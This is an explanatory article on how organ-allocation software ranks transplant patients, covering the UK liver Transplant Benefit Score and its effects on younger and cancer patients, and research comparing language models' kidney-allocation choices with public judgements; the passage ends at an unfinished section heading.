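Donors give a kidney only if their own patient gets one, so the transplants have to form closed loops. Patient-donor pair A can swap with B (worth 17) or D (worth 11), and B can also swap with C (worth 11). C and D cannot swap, because D's donor does not match C's patient, and no three pairs can form a loop. The program picks the swaps B with C and A with D, because together they are worth 22 and give all four patients a kidney. Swapping A with B is worth only 17 and leaves C and D without transplants.

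A loop through all four pairs would score higher, with a total of 27. A's donor would give to B's patient, B's to C's, C's to D's and D's to A's. But hospitals usually operate on everyone in a loop at about the same time, so that no donor can back out once their relative has a kidney. A loop of four pairs needs eight operations, so many exchange schemes limit loops to three pairs.

The program in this example finds a maximum and makes no moral judgement. Any other program that solved the problem correctly would reach the same total. People made the moral choices when they set the weights and the limit on loops. If they had given the two transplants between A and B a weight of 12 each, that swap would have a total weight of 24, and the program would choose two transplants over four. Some schemes prevent this by maximising the number of transplants first and using the weights only to choose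 between equally large sets.

### The UK's Transplant Benefit Score

Until 2018, a donated liver in the UK usually went first to the nearest transplant centre, where doctors tended to give it to the sickest suitable patient. The National Liver Offering Scheme replaced this arrangement for livers from brain-dead donors.

The software ranks most adults who are not in immediate danger by their Transplant Benefit Score. NHS Blood and Transplant's allocation policy defines the score as the patient's expected "utility" from the transplant minus their predicted "need". Other descriptions are more specific but don't match each other. *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*, which NHS Blood and Transplant presented to hospital staff before the launch, defines the score as the area between two survival curves over five years. *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude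 younger patients?*, by Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, at one point describes it as a comparison of the patient's chances of surviving five years with and without a transplant.

A survival curve plots the chance that a patient is still alive at each moment. The area under it, up to five years, is the average time the patient would live within those five years. If someone were certain to live for one year and then had a 50% chance of living through all of the next four, and otherwise died at once, the area would be 1 + 0.5 × 4, or three years. In these terms:

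Transplant Benefit Score = expected days alive in the next five years with this liver − expected days alive in the next five years without a transplant

The size of the scores shows that they measure days of life over five years, not a difference between two probabilities of surviving that long. NHS Blood and Transplant's presentation gives three sample patients scores of about 304, 690 and 764. These are plausible as days, since five years have about 1,826, but a difference between two probabilities could not exceed 1. The distinction matters because a score based only on the chance of surviving five years would treat a patient likely to die next month the same as one likely to die in the fourth year.

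To predict the two curves, statisticians used records of patients who joined the waiting list or had a transplant between 2006 and 2012. They fitted Cox regression, a standard model that starts from the survival curve of a reference patient and multiplies the risk of death up or down for each fact about the actual patient. They fitted separate models for survival on the list and survival after a transplant, each with one version for patients with liver cancer and another for everyone else.

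The curve for survival without a transplant is harder to estimate. Doctors had generally transplanted the sickest patients first, so these patients left the waiting-list records when they were most likely to die. Without adjustment, the records would make waiting look safer than it was. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a methods paper from November 2021, describes how statisticians corrected for this by giving more weight to similar patients who had stayed on the list. This works only if the records include whatever led doctors to choose one patient over another. Few people wait longer than two years, so there was little data for the later part of the five-year curve.

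The first version of the score used 28 facts, 21 about the patient and seven about the donor. The current policy lists 22. It no longer includes the patient's sex, potassium level, diabetes, time on the list or encephalopathy (confusion caused by liver disease), or the donor's body mass index. It still lists whether the patient is in hospital, although the service set that factor to zero in 2023.

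Before launch, the developers simulated four ways of allocating livers, using 1,287 patients who joined the list in 2013 and 629 donors.

| Method | Deaths, or removals because the patient got worse | Expected patient-years of survival |
|---|---|---|
| The system at the time | 93 | 4,581 |
| Shortest predicted survival without a transplant first | 48 | 5,187 |
| Longest predicted survival after a transplant first | 95 | 4,779 |
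| Greatest predicted benefit first | 48 | 5,262 |

Ranking by benefit did much better than the old system, and on these figures NHS Blood and Transplant expected it to save 45 more lives a year. But it did little better than ranking by urgency alone. The number of deaths was the same, and expected survival rose by only 75 patient-years, or about 1.4%. Narayanan and colleagues explain that when expected survival after a transplant is capped at five years, it is about the same for most groups of patients, roughly four and a half years. The score subtracts expected survival without a transplant from this nearly constant figure, so although the service presented the score as a measure of benefit, it mostly measures how soon people will die without a transplant.

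### How a five-year limit changes the ranking

The following invented example compares two patients who are both suitable for the same liver.

| | Patient aged 62 | Patient aged 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected years without a transplant | 1.1 | 4.0 |
| Expected years with this liver | 12.1 | 30.0 |
| **Years gained over a lifetime** | **11.0** | **26.0** |
| Years without a transplant, counting only the next five | 1.0 | 3.2 |
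| Years with this liver, counting only the next five | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| **Years gained within five years** | **3.4** | **1.3** |
| Approximate score in days | 1,240 | 475 |

The younger patient would gain 15 more years than the older one, but nearly all of that gain comes after the fifth year and isn't counted, so the older patient is offered the organ.

This doesn't by itself make the ranking wrong. If the 62-year-old gets this liver, the 28-year-old may live long enough to get another, but the 62-year-old is unlikely to survive the wait if the 28-year-old gets it. Comparing the years each would gain from a single liver ignores this, and a rule that only maximised years gained would let many older patients die. But the argument is weaker if the younger patient is repeatedly passed over. The software ranks everyone again for each new donor, and time already spent waiting earns no points of its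 own, so the next liver may go to another patient in their sixties.

A patient group raised the problem in 2015, three years before the launch. Narayanan and colleagues quote its warning that "capping survival at five years in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients". The group also pointed out that children had priority for some livers, while young adults had to compete with all other adults. It added that a long wait could leave a young person without a career or a family.

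The developers used five years because they had no data for a longer period. Narayanan and colleagues call this a mismatch between the target variable, here days of life within five years, and the construct the designers care about, here life gained. Their essay builds on a paper by the same four researchers. *Against Predictive Optimization* argues that such flaws recur when institutions use predictions to make decisions about people, and that institutions should often reject the practice. The researchers are less critical of the liver scheme because somebody has to ration livers quickly and on some principle, and they think health is more predictable than crime.

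They also criticise how people look for unfairness in such systems. Public descriptions of the liver score list the facts that go into it, and readers check the list for age or sex. But in the example above, the five-year limit would reduce the younger patient's score even without either patient's age, as long as their blood tests predicted the same survival.

### Younger patients and patients with cancer

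Younger adults waited longer under the new scheme. BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported that patients aged 26 to 39 used to wait 172 days on average, about 40 days longer than those over 60. After the change, the gap grew to 156 days. The gap became about four times as long, but the wait itself did not, although the headline suggests it did.

Average waits can differ between younger and older patients because they have different diseases. Researchers therefore compared scores at similar levels of illness. They used data on patients assessed by the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh between 2002 and 2023, as well as synthetic data. UKELD, shown in the table, is the UK's measure of how severe liver disease is.

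| Median | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| UKELD severity score | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant, in days | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted survival with a transplant, in days | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two groups were equally ill by this measure, but the older patients' median score was nearly twice as high. Almost all the difference came from predicted survival without a transplant. Some older patients with a UKELD below 49, the usual minimum for joining the list, could score high enough to expect an offer, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60. The scores used in the US and by Eurotransplant, an organ-sharing network in continental Europe, did not favour either group.

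Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority however ill they were. The Edinburgh figures support a weaker claim, that younger patients have to be much sicker. They do not show that the score wrongly predicts how long younger patients survive. A person of 30 may well outlive a person of 65 who has the same blood results. But the waiting-list data behind that prediction are sparse after two years, when the difference between them would matter most.

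Nigel Heaton, a liver surgeon, told the BBC that younger patients may not die soon but get weaker as they wait, which makes a successful transplant less likely. He also thought it relevant that many were born with liver disease and had not caused it by drinking. Better data on decline could address his first objection, which is about how much patients benefit. It would not address the second, which is about what patients deserve, because survival scores are designed to exclude that.

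Patients with cancer were at a disadvantage for a different reason. Attia, Rowe, Harrison and two co-authors (2023) reported results that made no medical sense in a letter to *The Lancet*, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*. As Narayanan and colleagues explain, the score predicted that a patient with cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without it. Longer predicted survival without a transplant means a smaller benefit, so adding a tumour to a patient's record could move them down the list. For about the first three years, patients with cancer rarely got livers through the score.

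The likely cause is that the software uses separate models for patients with and without cancer. Patients who joined the list with cancer had much healthier livers, with a median bilirubin of 21 micromoles per litre compared with 57 for the others. There were also only 660 of them in the original data, against 3,859 patients without cancer. Each model might describe its own group fairly well and still give absurd results when the software ranks both groups on one list. A reader could look up every weight in both models and still miss this problem, which becomes visible only when someone runs the same invented patient through both and compares the results.

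People inside the service noticed the effect before outsiders wrote about it. The committee that monitors the scheme had raised concerns about how few offers went to patients with cancer. In November 2019 the service's liver advisory group agreed to set up a working group on updating the score. The correction took effect nearly three years later, in October 2022.

The September 2019 fault came from an untested change that reached the liver software on the day the service introduced new schemes for kidneys and pancreases. It had nothing to do with statistics. A surgeon who received an offer in the next eight days could hardly have noticed the fault, because an offer names one patient and doesn't show who is missing from the list.

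### Has the scheme saved lives?

*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) compared national records from before and after the change. In the first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell, patients survived longer from the day they joined it, and survival after a transplant was no worse. Some of the paper's authors had developed the scheme, but the data come from a national registry, and the scheme's critics accept that deaths fell. A larger share of livers went to older patients and a smaller share to younger ones. Death rates on the list also became more even across age groups, which suggests that the old system had been failing older patients.

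The longer record is less clear. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died waiting or became too ill to stay on the list within a year of joining it, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's ninety-month review. Since then, the share has ranged from 6% to 12%, though the pandemic disrupted several of those years. Survival one year after a transplant has not changed significantly.

Comparing results before and after the change also cannot show that the score itself caused the improvement. The scheme began sharing livers nationally at the same time, so a very ill patient in one region could receive a liver from another. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that national sharing and a better estimate of urgency account for the improvement. In the simulation, ranking by urgency alone prevented just as many deaths, which fits their view. The UK's old urgency score was also a statistical formula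 and predicted less well, so these findings do not mean the UK should return to it.

The 2022 update changed the weights for cancer and other parts of the model. The working group had found that the original model treated every patient who joined after 2012 as if they had joined in its earliest year, which was 2006 for most patients and 2009 for those with cancer. The choice of year greatly affected predicted survival. The group agreed to assign new patients to the most recent group of years, keep only factors with a statistically significant effect, and replace the waiting-list curve with one based partly on other registries and on what doctors considered realistic. So human judgement now directly shapes part of the prediction, as well as the choice of what to predict.

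None of these corrections removed the five-year limit. Narayanan and colleagues suggest three ways to help younger patients: collect data over longer periods, constrain the software so that recipients' ages match an agreed goal, or stop using age. Leaving out age would be easiest to explain, but the software would then ignore a real risk factor, and some older patients who would otherwise have received a liver in time would die. As Krishna Menon, president of the British Transplantation Society, told the BBC, helping one group "will inevitably disadvantage another group". This trade-off is a reason to state openly who should have priority, but it does not justify keeping the present order.

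The policy in force since October 2025 still uses the score, and the new priority for children that The News International reported in December 2026 applies only to hearts. For livers, the notable change in 2026 was in supply. In *Potential for hundreds more liver transplants* (2026), the British Liver Trust welcomed the approval for NHS use of a procedure in which a machine pumps oxygenated blood for two hours through a liver still in the donor's body. Hundreds of extra livers would make a large difference, as 584 adults were on the active list at the end of March 2025. Surgeons use the procedure for donors whose hearts have stopped. The score does not rank patients for livers from these donors, so the extra organs would mostly go to patients whom doctors had selected.

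### Where people still decide

Clinicians decide who joins the waiting list and supply the data the software uses. At launch, the service asked hospitals to update every adult's record at least every three months. A patient whose bilirubin has doubled since the last update still has the old score, so the ranking depends on how current hospital records are as well as on the formula.

Surgeons can only accept or decline an offer for the named patient, and they often decline. Of the 9,915 named offers in the first ninety months, 6,788 involved livers that surgeons eventually transplanted into somebody. Half of the patients who received such an offer had one or two, but 69 had at least eleven, and one had 34. A patient with a high score may therefore receive offers but still wait a long time for one that a surgeon accepts.

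If the surgeons of seven named patients decline a liver because of its condition or the donor's, the service offers it to all centres at once. Each centre can accept it for any suitable patient, and if several centres want it, the one highest in the offering order gets it. In the first ninety months, 2,006 livers reached this fast-track stage after centres had declined them at every earlier stage, and surgeons transplanted 777 of them. People therefore choose who receives the livers that are not placed through the ranked list. These livers tend to be riskier, and a doctor's knowledge of a particular patient probably matters most for them.

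The service also suspended the rule on named patients from 27 March to 9 July 2020, during the first wave of Covid-19. A centre that received an offer for one patient could then consider the liver for any of its patients. The service can therefore return the choice to doctors, but it normally does not, because a centre that could redirect livers would favour its own patients over patients elsewhere.

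Patients have little power to challenge a score. The scheme became widely known through the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who had been waiting for two years when she spoke to the BBC. According to Narayanan and colleagues, she learned of the score by accident and found that her doctors knew little about it and could not override it, and that there was no appeal. She discovered how much age mattered by trying out a web calculator that a surgeon's team had built. The allocation policy mentions mechanisms for exceptional cases that its guidelines do not cover, but these are not the same as a right to contest a score.

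In the UK, a National Appeals Panel decides whether patients who fail the normal criteria for a liver transplant may join the list. Each of the seven transplant centres has one vote, except the centre making the appeal, and an appeal needs four votes to succeed. The panel received 149 appeals from 2011 to 2020 and approved 128. Among adults who then had a transplant, 90% were alive five years later, so doctors judging individual cases found patients who did well despite failing the normal criteria. Approval does not normally improve a patient's place in the queue, but in the US the national board can change a patient's score. This helps unusual patients but also rewards hospitals that argue well for their patients.

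Narayanan and colleagues think that predictive software pushes institutions towards utilitarianism, the view that the right choice is the one that does the most good overall. Years of life are easy to add up, while no committee wants to decide how many points to deduct for a history of drinking. But the UK scheme doesn't only maximise survival. It has a separate list for people with rarer conditions, for whom the score is a poor guide, and ranks them by waiting time. For some donors, a random draw decides whether this list is used. The planned chance at launch was 3%, and it is now 10%, based on the share of such patients among those joining the overall waiting list. People can build fairness into an allocation formula, but they have to decide on it explicitly. That can be an advantage, because a written rule is easier to debate than the habits of individual doctors.

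### Machine learning in transplant practice

The scores above use decades-old statistical methods. Newer machine learning, including neural networks, can combine more facts and find patterns that nobody specified. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation* (Kourounis, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the position of the European Society for Organ Transplantation, reports that researchers are developing AI to match donors with recipients, predict outcomes and read images, but that relatively few tools have entered routine care. Language models in transplantation have so far been proposed mainly as aids for administration, research and communication with patients.

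The society wants AI to "augment, not replace" human expertise, but it warns of two risks. Clinicians may defer to a recommendation even when other evidence is better, a tendency called automation bias. Inexperienced or hurried doctors are most at risk, including surgeons with 45 minutes to answer an offer. Clinicians may also lose skills they no longer practise, or never acquire them, so the society suggests regular practice with the AI switched off. Explanations are only a partial remedy, because a plausible explanation can make doctors more confident in a mistaken recommendation.

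Primc (2026), in *Beyond generic principles*, also finds that machine learning in the strict sense remains mostly at the research or pilot stage. Bhat (2026), in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, reports that speakers at the Toronto event described continuing problems with data quality, fairness and fitting the tools into hospital work. Primc cites reviews that found machine learning predicts outcomes more accurately than scores such as MELD, but argues that how much weight accuracy deserves depends on the decision.

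Primc proposes analysing a system in three steps. The first is to record the task, the type of model and the stage of the transplant process where the model is used. The second is to work out who is owed what at that stage. The third is to ask how the model's properties affect those obligations, so a model that passes at one stage can still fail at another.

Suppose a neural network predicts how long a patient would live with a particular kidney more accurately than any readable formula, but nobody can explain its predictions. Primc suggests that a surgeon might reasonably use it when deciding whether to accept an offer, provided the patient consents. The patient bears most of the risk and can refuse. When the same network ranks a national waiting list, a mistake in one patient's favour deprives another of the organ, and that patient has not agreed to the network's use. Everyone on the list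 has a claim to know why others were ranked above them, so Primc thinks allocation may require a more explainable model even if it is less accurate.

Accuracy also affects fairness, because a less accurate ranking sends some organs to the wrong people. If an opaque model prevented many more deaths than a clear formula, patients might reasonably prefer it. The case for using an explainable formula is strongest when the opaque model is only slightly more accurate, or when people cannot tell whether it is predicting the right thing.

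Primc adds that explaining individual predictions is not enough to make the ranking as a whole open to inspection. The UK's liver score supports this point, although far simpler than a neural network. Anyone with the tables could have explained a patient's score factor by factor. But someone had to compare whole groups of patients, and know what result to expect, to find that cancer raised predicted survival or that equally ill patients scored very differently at 30 and at 65.

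## Do language models make the moral choices people make?

In the allocation schemes described above, committees set the software's priorities. Some researchers would rather derive those priorities from the public's judgements. Others have given the same choices to language models and compared the answers with people's. The models' answers mostly match people's in easy cases. In hard cases, the models often rank the considerations differently, and they rarely choose a coin flip when they have the option. All of these experiments were simulations or surveys.

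### Three ways to give a machine moral standards

A hospital once woke a transplant surgeon at three in the morning and gave him a few minutes to choose which patient would receive a kidney. He was groggy, could not review the charts, and presumably liked some of his patients more than others. In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) want software that could show such a surgeon what he would think if he were rested, informed and unbiased. They compare three ways of building it.

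In the top-down method, programmers write down moral principles and the computer applies them to the facts. An absolute rule against lying is fairly easy to program, but it forbids a lie that would save a friend from an assassin. Applying a rule to produce the best consequences requires information about everyone affected, far into the future. Lists of duties that can outweigh one another are closer to how people think, but the computer then needs a method for determining which duty takes priority. Whoever picks the principles also has to justify them to people who hold different ones.

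The bottom-up method starts from cases. A thousand people might each describe a hundred moral problems and judge a hundred written by others, and a machine-learning system would search the wording for features that predict their judgements. Nobody has to choose a moral theory, but the system needs a huge amount of data because any word might matter. Even an accurate prediction would come without anything a patient could recognise as a reason. Language models have a similar problem because they also learn mostly from examples.

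Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg prefer a hybrid, in which people supply the morally relevant facts and machine learning works out how those facts combine. It has seven steps:

1. Ask people to describe moral problems in the field.
2. Ask them which facts are morally relevant.
3. Edit the list for clarity, repetition and gaps.
4. Construct cases in which the facts conflict.
5. Ask people to judge those cases.
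6. Fit a model to each person's answers.
7. Test the model on new cases and improve it.

The researchers would then correct the models for ignorance, confusion and bias. They could, for instance, give some participants more information and measure how much the answers change. The surgeon would still decide, but if a model of his own judgements produced a different answer, he would have a reason to reconsider.

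### From survey answers to tie-breaking weights

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) tried a method of this kind on kidney exchange in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*. Their system is an optimisation program, not a language model, and its weights come from a survey.

The researchers first asked 100 people online to name four facts about patients that should affect who gets a kidney and four that should not. People named age 80 times as something that should count and 10 times as something that should not. For behaviour that affects health, such as drinking, the figures were 53 and 5, and for general health they were 44 and 9. Having dependents came fourth, with 18 and 5, and the researchers left it out. The instructions had mentioned age as an example, which probably increased its lead.

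Another 289 people then compared eight invented patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and was either otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. Eight patients make 28 pairs, and every participant judged all of them. To turn the answers into weights, Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which treats each choice as a contest between two players with scores *p*:

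Chance that people choose patient i over patient j = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

Suppose 100 people compare three patients, A, B and C, two at a time. 63 choose A over B, 72 choose A over C, and 58 choose B over C. If A's score is set at 1, the best-fitting scores are 0.57 for B and 0.40 for C. The formula then predicts 64, 71 and 59. The match is not exact because two adjustable scores have to fit three results.

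In the real survey, age counted for more than drinking, but other facts could outweigh it. The healthy 30-year-old light drinker had a score of 1, a healthy 30-year-old heavy drinker 0.103, and a healthy 70-year-old light drinker 0.070. From these scores, the formula predicts that about 60% of people would choose the 30-year-old heavy drinker over the 70-year-old. If the heavy drinker also had cancer, the score would fall to 0.036, and about 66% would choose the 70-year-old.

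Like some existing exchange schemes, the software maximises the number of transplants first and uses the scores only to break ties. Suppose one patient-donor pair can swap with either of two others, but not both. Each swap gives two transplants, so the software uses the scores to choose between them. If the other two patients are both light drinkers, a 30-year-old with cancer in remission (0.236) goes ahead of an otherwise healthy 70-year-old (0.070). The software would choose a loop with three transplants over either swap, whoever the patients were. Using the scores only for ties is sensible, because nobody in the survey had judged whether one young patient should count for more than two old ones.

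Freedman and colleagues ran 20 simulations of five years each. The program matched about 62% of pairs with or without the scores. But when the scores broke ties, it matched patients with the most popular profile nearly twice as often as those with the least popular. Nearly all of the effect fell on pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB, so a tie-breaking rule can matter a great deal to patients who get few chances. Scores that were almost equal to one another but kept the same order gave nearly the same results. The researchers do not recommend using their scores in a real exchange, which would need expert advice, a say for patients and doctors, and profiles that cover more than two ages.

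### Fourteen choices between two patients

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) put choices like these to nine language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and three versions of Gemini, and compared the answers with those of people in earlier studies. Those people had "no specified medical training", according to the university's announcement of the research, also titled *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026). Euronews was therefore wrong to contrast the AI's answer with "a human doctor's" in the headline of *Who deserves a transplant?* (2026).

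The first experiment used 14 choices between two patients, each described by age, daily drinks and number of dependent children. The patients differed in only one of these facts in nine of the choices, and in two or more in the other five. Each model went through the list 60 times.

When the patients differed only in age or drinking, the models nearly always chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker, as most people did. Most people also favoured the patient with more children, but Claude usually chose the one with fewer. Between two 32-year-old non-drinkers, it chose a parent of one over a parent of two in 92% of runs, while GPT-4o always chose the parent of two. The order of the descriptions may partly explain Claude's result. The patient with fewer children came first in all three choices that varied only the number of children, and swapping the order changed Claude's preferred patient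 in about five of the 14 choices.

The models also disagreed with one another. When a 32-year-old parent of two competed with a childless 18-year-old and neither drank, GPT-4o always chose the 18-year-old, and Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the parent in 97% of runs. A hospital that asked a language model for advice would get a different policy depending on which company's model it used.

People chose against the majority in 17.3% of their responses. The eight models that Dickerson and colleagues list departed from their own most common answer in 0.2% (Llama 3.3) to 6.2% (Claude) of responses. The models' percentages measure consistency, not agreement with people, so a model could score zero by always giving the kidney to the patient fewer people chose.

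### When one fact decides everything

In the second experiment, each model judged each of the 28 pairs from Freedman and colleagues' survey 30 times. The table shows how often people and two of the models chose each patient, as a percentage of the comparisons in which that patient appeared.

| Patient | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, light drinker, healthy | 94 | 100 | 100 |
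| 30, light drinker, cancer | 77 | 81 | 85 |
| 30, heavy drinker, healthy | 63 | 72 | 43 |
| 70, light drinker, healthy | 56 | 47 | 68 |
| 30, heavy drinker, cancer | 44 | 53 | 34 |
| 70, light drinker, cancer | 36 | 31 | 51 |
| 70, heavy drinker, healthy | 24 | 16 | 11 |
| 70, heavy drinker, cancer | 6 | 0 | 7 |

DeepSeek-R1 ranked all four younger patients above all four older ones, and Llama ranked all four light drinkers above all four heavy drinkers. Dickerson and colleagues call this dominance by a single attribute, where the other attributes matter only between patients who are the same on that one. People don't rank patients this way, since they put the healthy 70-year-old light drinker above the 30-year-old heavy drinker with cancer.

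DeepSeek-R1 must have chosen an older patient over a 30-year-old in a few cases, because its lowest-ranked 30-year-old won only 53% of contests. A 30-year-old who always beat the four older patients would win at least four contests out of seven, or 57%.

Five of the nine models ranked the healthy 70-year-old light drinker above the healthy 30-year-old heavy drinker, reversing the public's order. Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.5 Pro matched the public's order throughout. But when each question came in a fresh conversation, GPT-4o and Claude switched from putting drinking ahead of age to putting age strictly first, so calling either order the model's values would be misleading.

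Strict priorities can be reasonable. The UK liver scheme gives strict priority to patients who will soon die, and a committee chose that rule, published it and can change it. Llama also puts one factor, drinking, above all others, but nobody decided that it should.

A third experiment separated easy cases from controversial ones. When one patient was better on every count, more than 90% of people typically made the same choice, and the models made it too. When some facts favoured one patient and some the other, most models often chose the patient most people had rejected. These models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a patient would gain and the hours the patient could work afterwards, and less to obesity and time on the waiting list.

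### Flipping a coin

Dickerson and colleagues then repeated the 14 choices with a third option, to flip a coin. People used it across most of the scenarios, but the models hardly ever did. Claude used it more than the other models. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference overall. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, made GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 choose the coin almost every time, but they also produced a lot of gibberish.

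A participant's choice to flip a coin is hard to interpret. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest that people may flip a coin when they see no significant difference between the patients. Hadi Hosseini, who led the Penn State work, told Fetzer that people may do it because they do not want "to accept agency". Participants might also think a lottery is the fairest way to treat two people with equal claims. A model that never flips a coin may still make defensible choices, so we can learn little from its rate of indecision alone. Checking whether a model chooses the coin flip in the same cases as people do is more informative.

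To check this, the researchers fine-tuned four smaller models, which means they trained existing models further on a small set of examples. They used 40 decisions from each of 132 people, training the models on the first 30 (3,960 in all) and testing them on the last 10. With two options, the accuracy of the best model, Qwen-3-14B, rose from 58% to 77%, where guessing would give about 50%. A decision tree, which is a simple flowchart, reached 78% when fitted to the same data.

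With a coin flip as a third option, Qwen's accuracy rose from 45% to 66% after training. All four models began choosing the coin only after training, but more than 60% of their flips were in cases where the person had picked a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

These tests asked one model to predict the decisions of 132 people who disagreed with each other, which limited its accuracy. So Dickerson and colleagues also tried to predict individuals. They gave larger models 20 of a person's decisions and had them predict the other 20. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 61% to 57% with these examples, while a small neural network trained on the same 20 decisions reached 82%. The decisions evidently contained a pattern that GPT-4o did not pick up from the prompt.

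### Ranking fifteen candidates

Choosing between two people is much simpler than ordering a waiting list. In *Ethical AI on the Waitlist*, Murray, Kim and colleagues (2025) used US transplant records to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro on longer lists. They first asked the models whether each of five kidneys was medically suitable for each of five patients. A kidney counted as a match if the donor and patient had compatible blood types and were within 12.5 centimetres of each other in height and 15 kilograms in weight.

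| Accuracy when the prompt included | Claude | GPT-4o | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No criteria | 78% | 69% | 72% |
| The criteria | 80% | 88% | 84% |
| The criteria and four worked examples | 87% | 75% | 85% |

Without the criteria, the models could not know the researchers' exact limits, so the first row partly measures guessing. The second row is more worrying because the prompt contained all the information needed, and a few lines of ordinary code would have got every pair right. Claude approved no unsuitable pairs but missed half of the suitable ones. Worked examples helped Claude but made GPT-4o worse, so a hospital could not assume that a longer prompt would be safer.

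Murray and colleagues then took 20 kidneys and gave the models 15 suitable candidates for each. In one task the model chose a single recipient, and in the other it ranked all 15. To compare groups across whole rankings, the researchers used Borda scores from voting theory. With *m* candidates, the candidate in position *k* gets *m* − *k* points, so in a list of 15 the first gets 14 points and the last gets none. A candidate who came first, third and eighth in three runs would score 14, 12 and 7, an average of 11. These scores can show that a group is always ranked in the middle, which counting only the winners would miss.

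The researchers ran each task with and without the patients' blood type, height and weight. Without those facts, GPT-4o and Claude chose women more often than their share of the candidates, while Gemini favoured men. Including the facts brought all three models closer to proportional shares. GPT-4o and Claude also chose ethnic minority candidates disproportionately often when the facts were missing, but Gemini did so when the facts were included. In one task, leaving out the facts made Gemini choose a Black candidate first less often, but in the other it made Gemini rank more Black candidates high.

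These shifts do not prove that the models are prejudiced. A fair rule could also produce unequal shares, because groups may differ in how long their members have waited or how far away they live. For one kidney, all three models put the only two candidates with blood type AB at the bottom. That may have been reasonable, because people with type AB can accept a kidney from a donor of any blood type and so have more chances of getting one. A better test for prejudice would change only a patient's sex or ethnicity and rerun the ranking. The results do show that the columns in the spreadsheet and the wording of the task can affect which groups rank highest.

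### What simple weights leave out

Many attempts to learn moral weights from people use a linear model, which multiplies each factor by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg doubted that morality works like this. Having five children may be a reason to give a patient a kidney, but perhaps not if the patient has been convicted of child abuse.

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the US public to look for such patterns. Several of the researchers had worked on the earlier kidney-exchange survey. Participants imagined sitting on a hospital committee, chose between pairs of patients and explained their choices.

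Ten of the 20 people used cut-offs or otherwise gave a fact uneven weight. One thought it mattered whether a patient had children, but not whether they had one or two. A linear model can't represent this, because it adds as many points for the second child as for the first. Some ignored waiting time until it reached about five years, because they had heard that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. Others counted children only if they were young, so the weight of one fact depended on another.

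People also counted heavy drinking against a patient for different reasons. Some saw it as a sign that the patient might not look after a new kidney, while others held the patient responsible for the disease. A single weight for drinking combines these two views, although they lead to different judgments about someone who gave up alcohol years ago.

Four participants changed their minds as they talked. One had said that a patient's future working hours should not matter, then found them useful as a sign of quality of life. Six were unsure of some of their judgements, and several wanted more information. Most said that adding up weighted points was close to what they did, but they could give only a rough order of importance, not exact weights.

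The twenty interviews show that a model can predict many of a person's choices while misdescribing how the person made them, though they cannot show how common each habit is. Decision trees can handle cut-offs, and neural networks can handle facts that depend on each other, though a neural network is harder to explain. Once fitted, none of these models changes its answer to the same case. A language model can at least discuss reasons, but the kidney experiments didn't test this because the prompts asked only for a choice in a fixed format.

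Thirteen of the participants thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, and 17 wanted caution and substantial human oversight. One liked the idea of following a computer that had been programmed fairly, because they would "not have to feel regret or guilt about it". A tired surgeon may welcome that relief, but it could also make people less careful about what they delegate.

### Is public opinion the right standard?

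These experiments use very simple descriptions of patients. In their main experiments, Dickerson and colleagues told the models that the operation almost always succeeds and that the patient who misses out will probably die within a year. Real allocation also depends on tissue matching, travel and law. The researchers accept that their results do not predict how a model would perform in a hospital. Simple cases do help to isolate values, because a doctor who picked the younger of two real patients might have done so for medical reasons.

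A harder question is whether a model should agree with the public at all. Most of the survey participants held heavy drinking against a patient, though many knew little about its effect on transplants. Transplant services have often refused to judge what patients deserve. The participants also came mainly from Western, educated and fairly rich societies. A model that gives less weight to a patient's children than those surveyed did may be fairer to childless people, as some of Keswani and colleagues' participants would argue.

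Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose asking what people would think if they were better informed. They borrow the idea from Thurgood Marshall, a US Supreme Court justice, who argued in the 1970s that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. This works well for factual mistakes but less well for bias, because somebody has to decide which opinions are biased. Nearly everyone surveyed agreed that race should not affect who gets a kidney, so a designer can safely leave it out. They disagreed about whether criminal records and dependants should count, and more information about kidneys would not settle that disagreement.

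Comparing one model with hundreds of people is also open to objection, because one person who answered the same question 60 times would probably be consistent too. Dickerson and colleagues reply that an institution would use a single system for many cases, so the system's tendencies would become policy. If it always chose the option most people prefer, the minority's view would never affect any patient.

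But making a system copy the public's disagreement would be a strange remedy. Suppose 83% of people would choose one patient and 17% the other. A system that always chose the first would agree with a randomly selected person 83% of the time. One that chose at random in the same proportions would agree only 72% of the time (0.83² + 0.17²), and it would treat identical patients differently. It would be better to follow Dickerson and colleagues' own recommendation that the system show several plausible choices and how often people favour each, and keep a record of when it declines to choose.

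### Moral competence and moral advice

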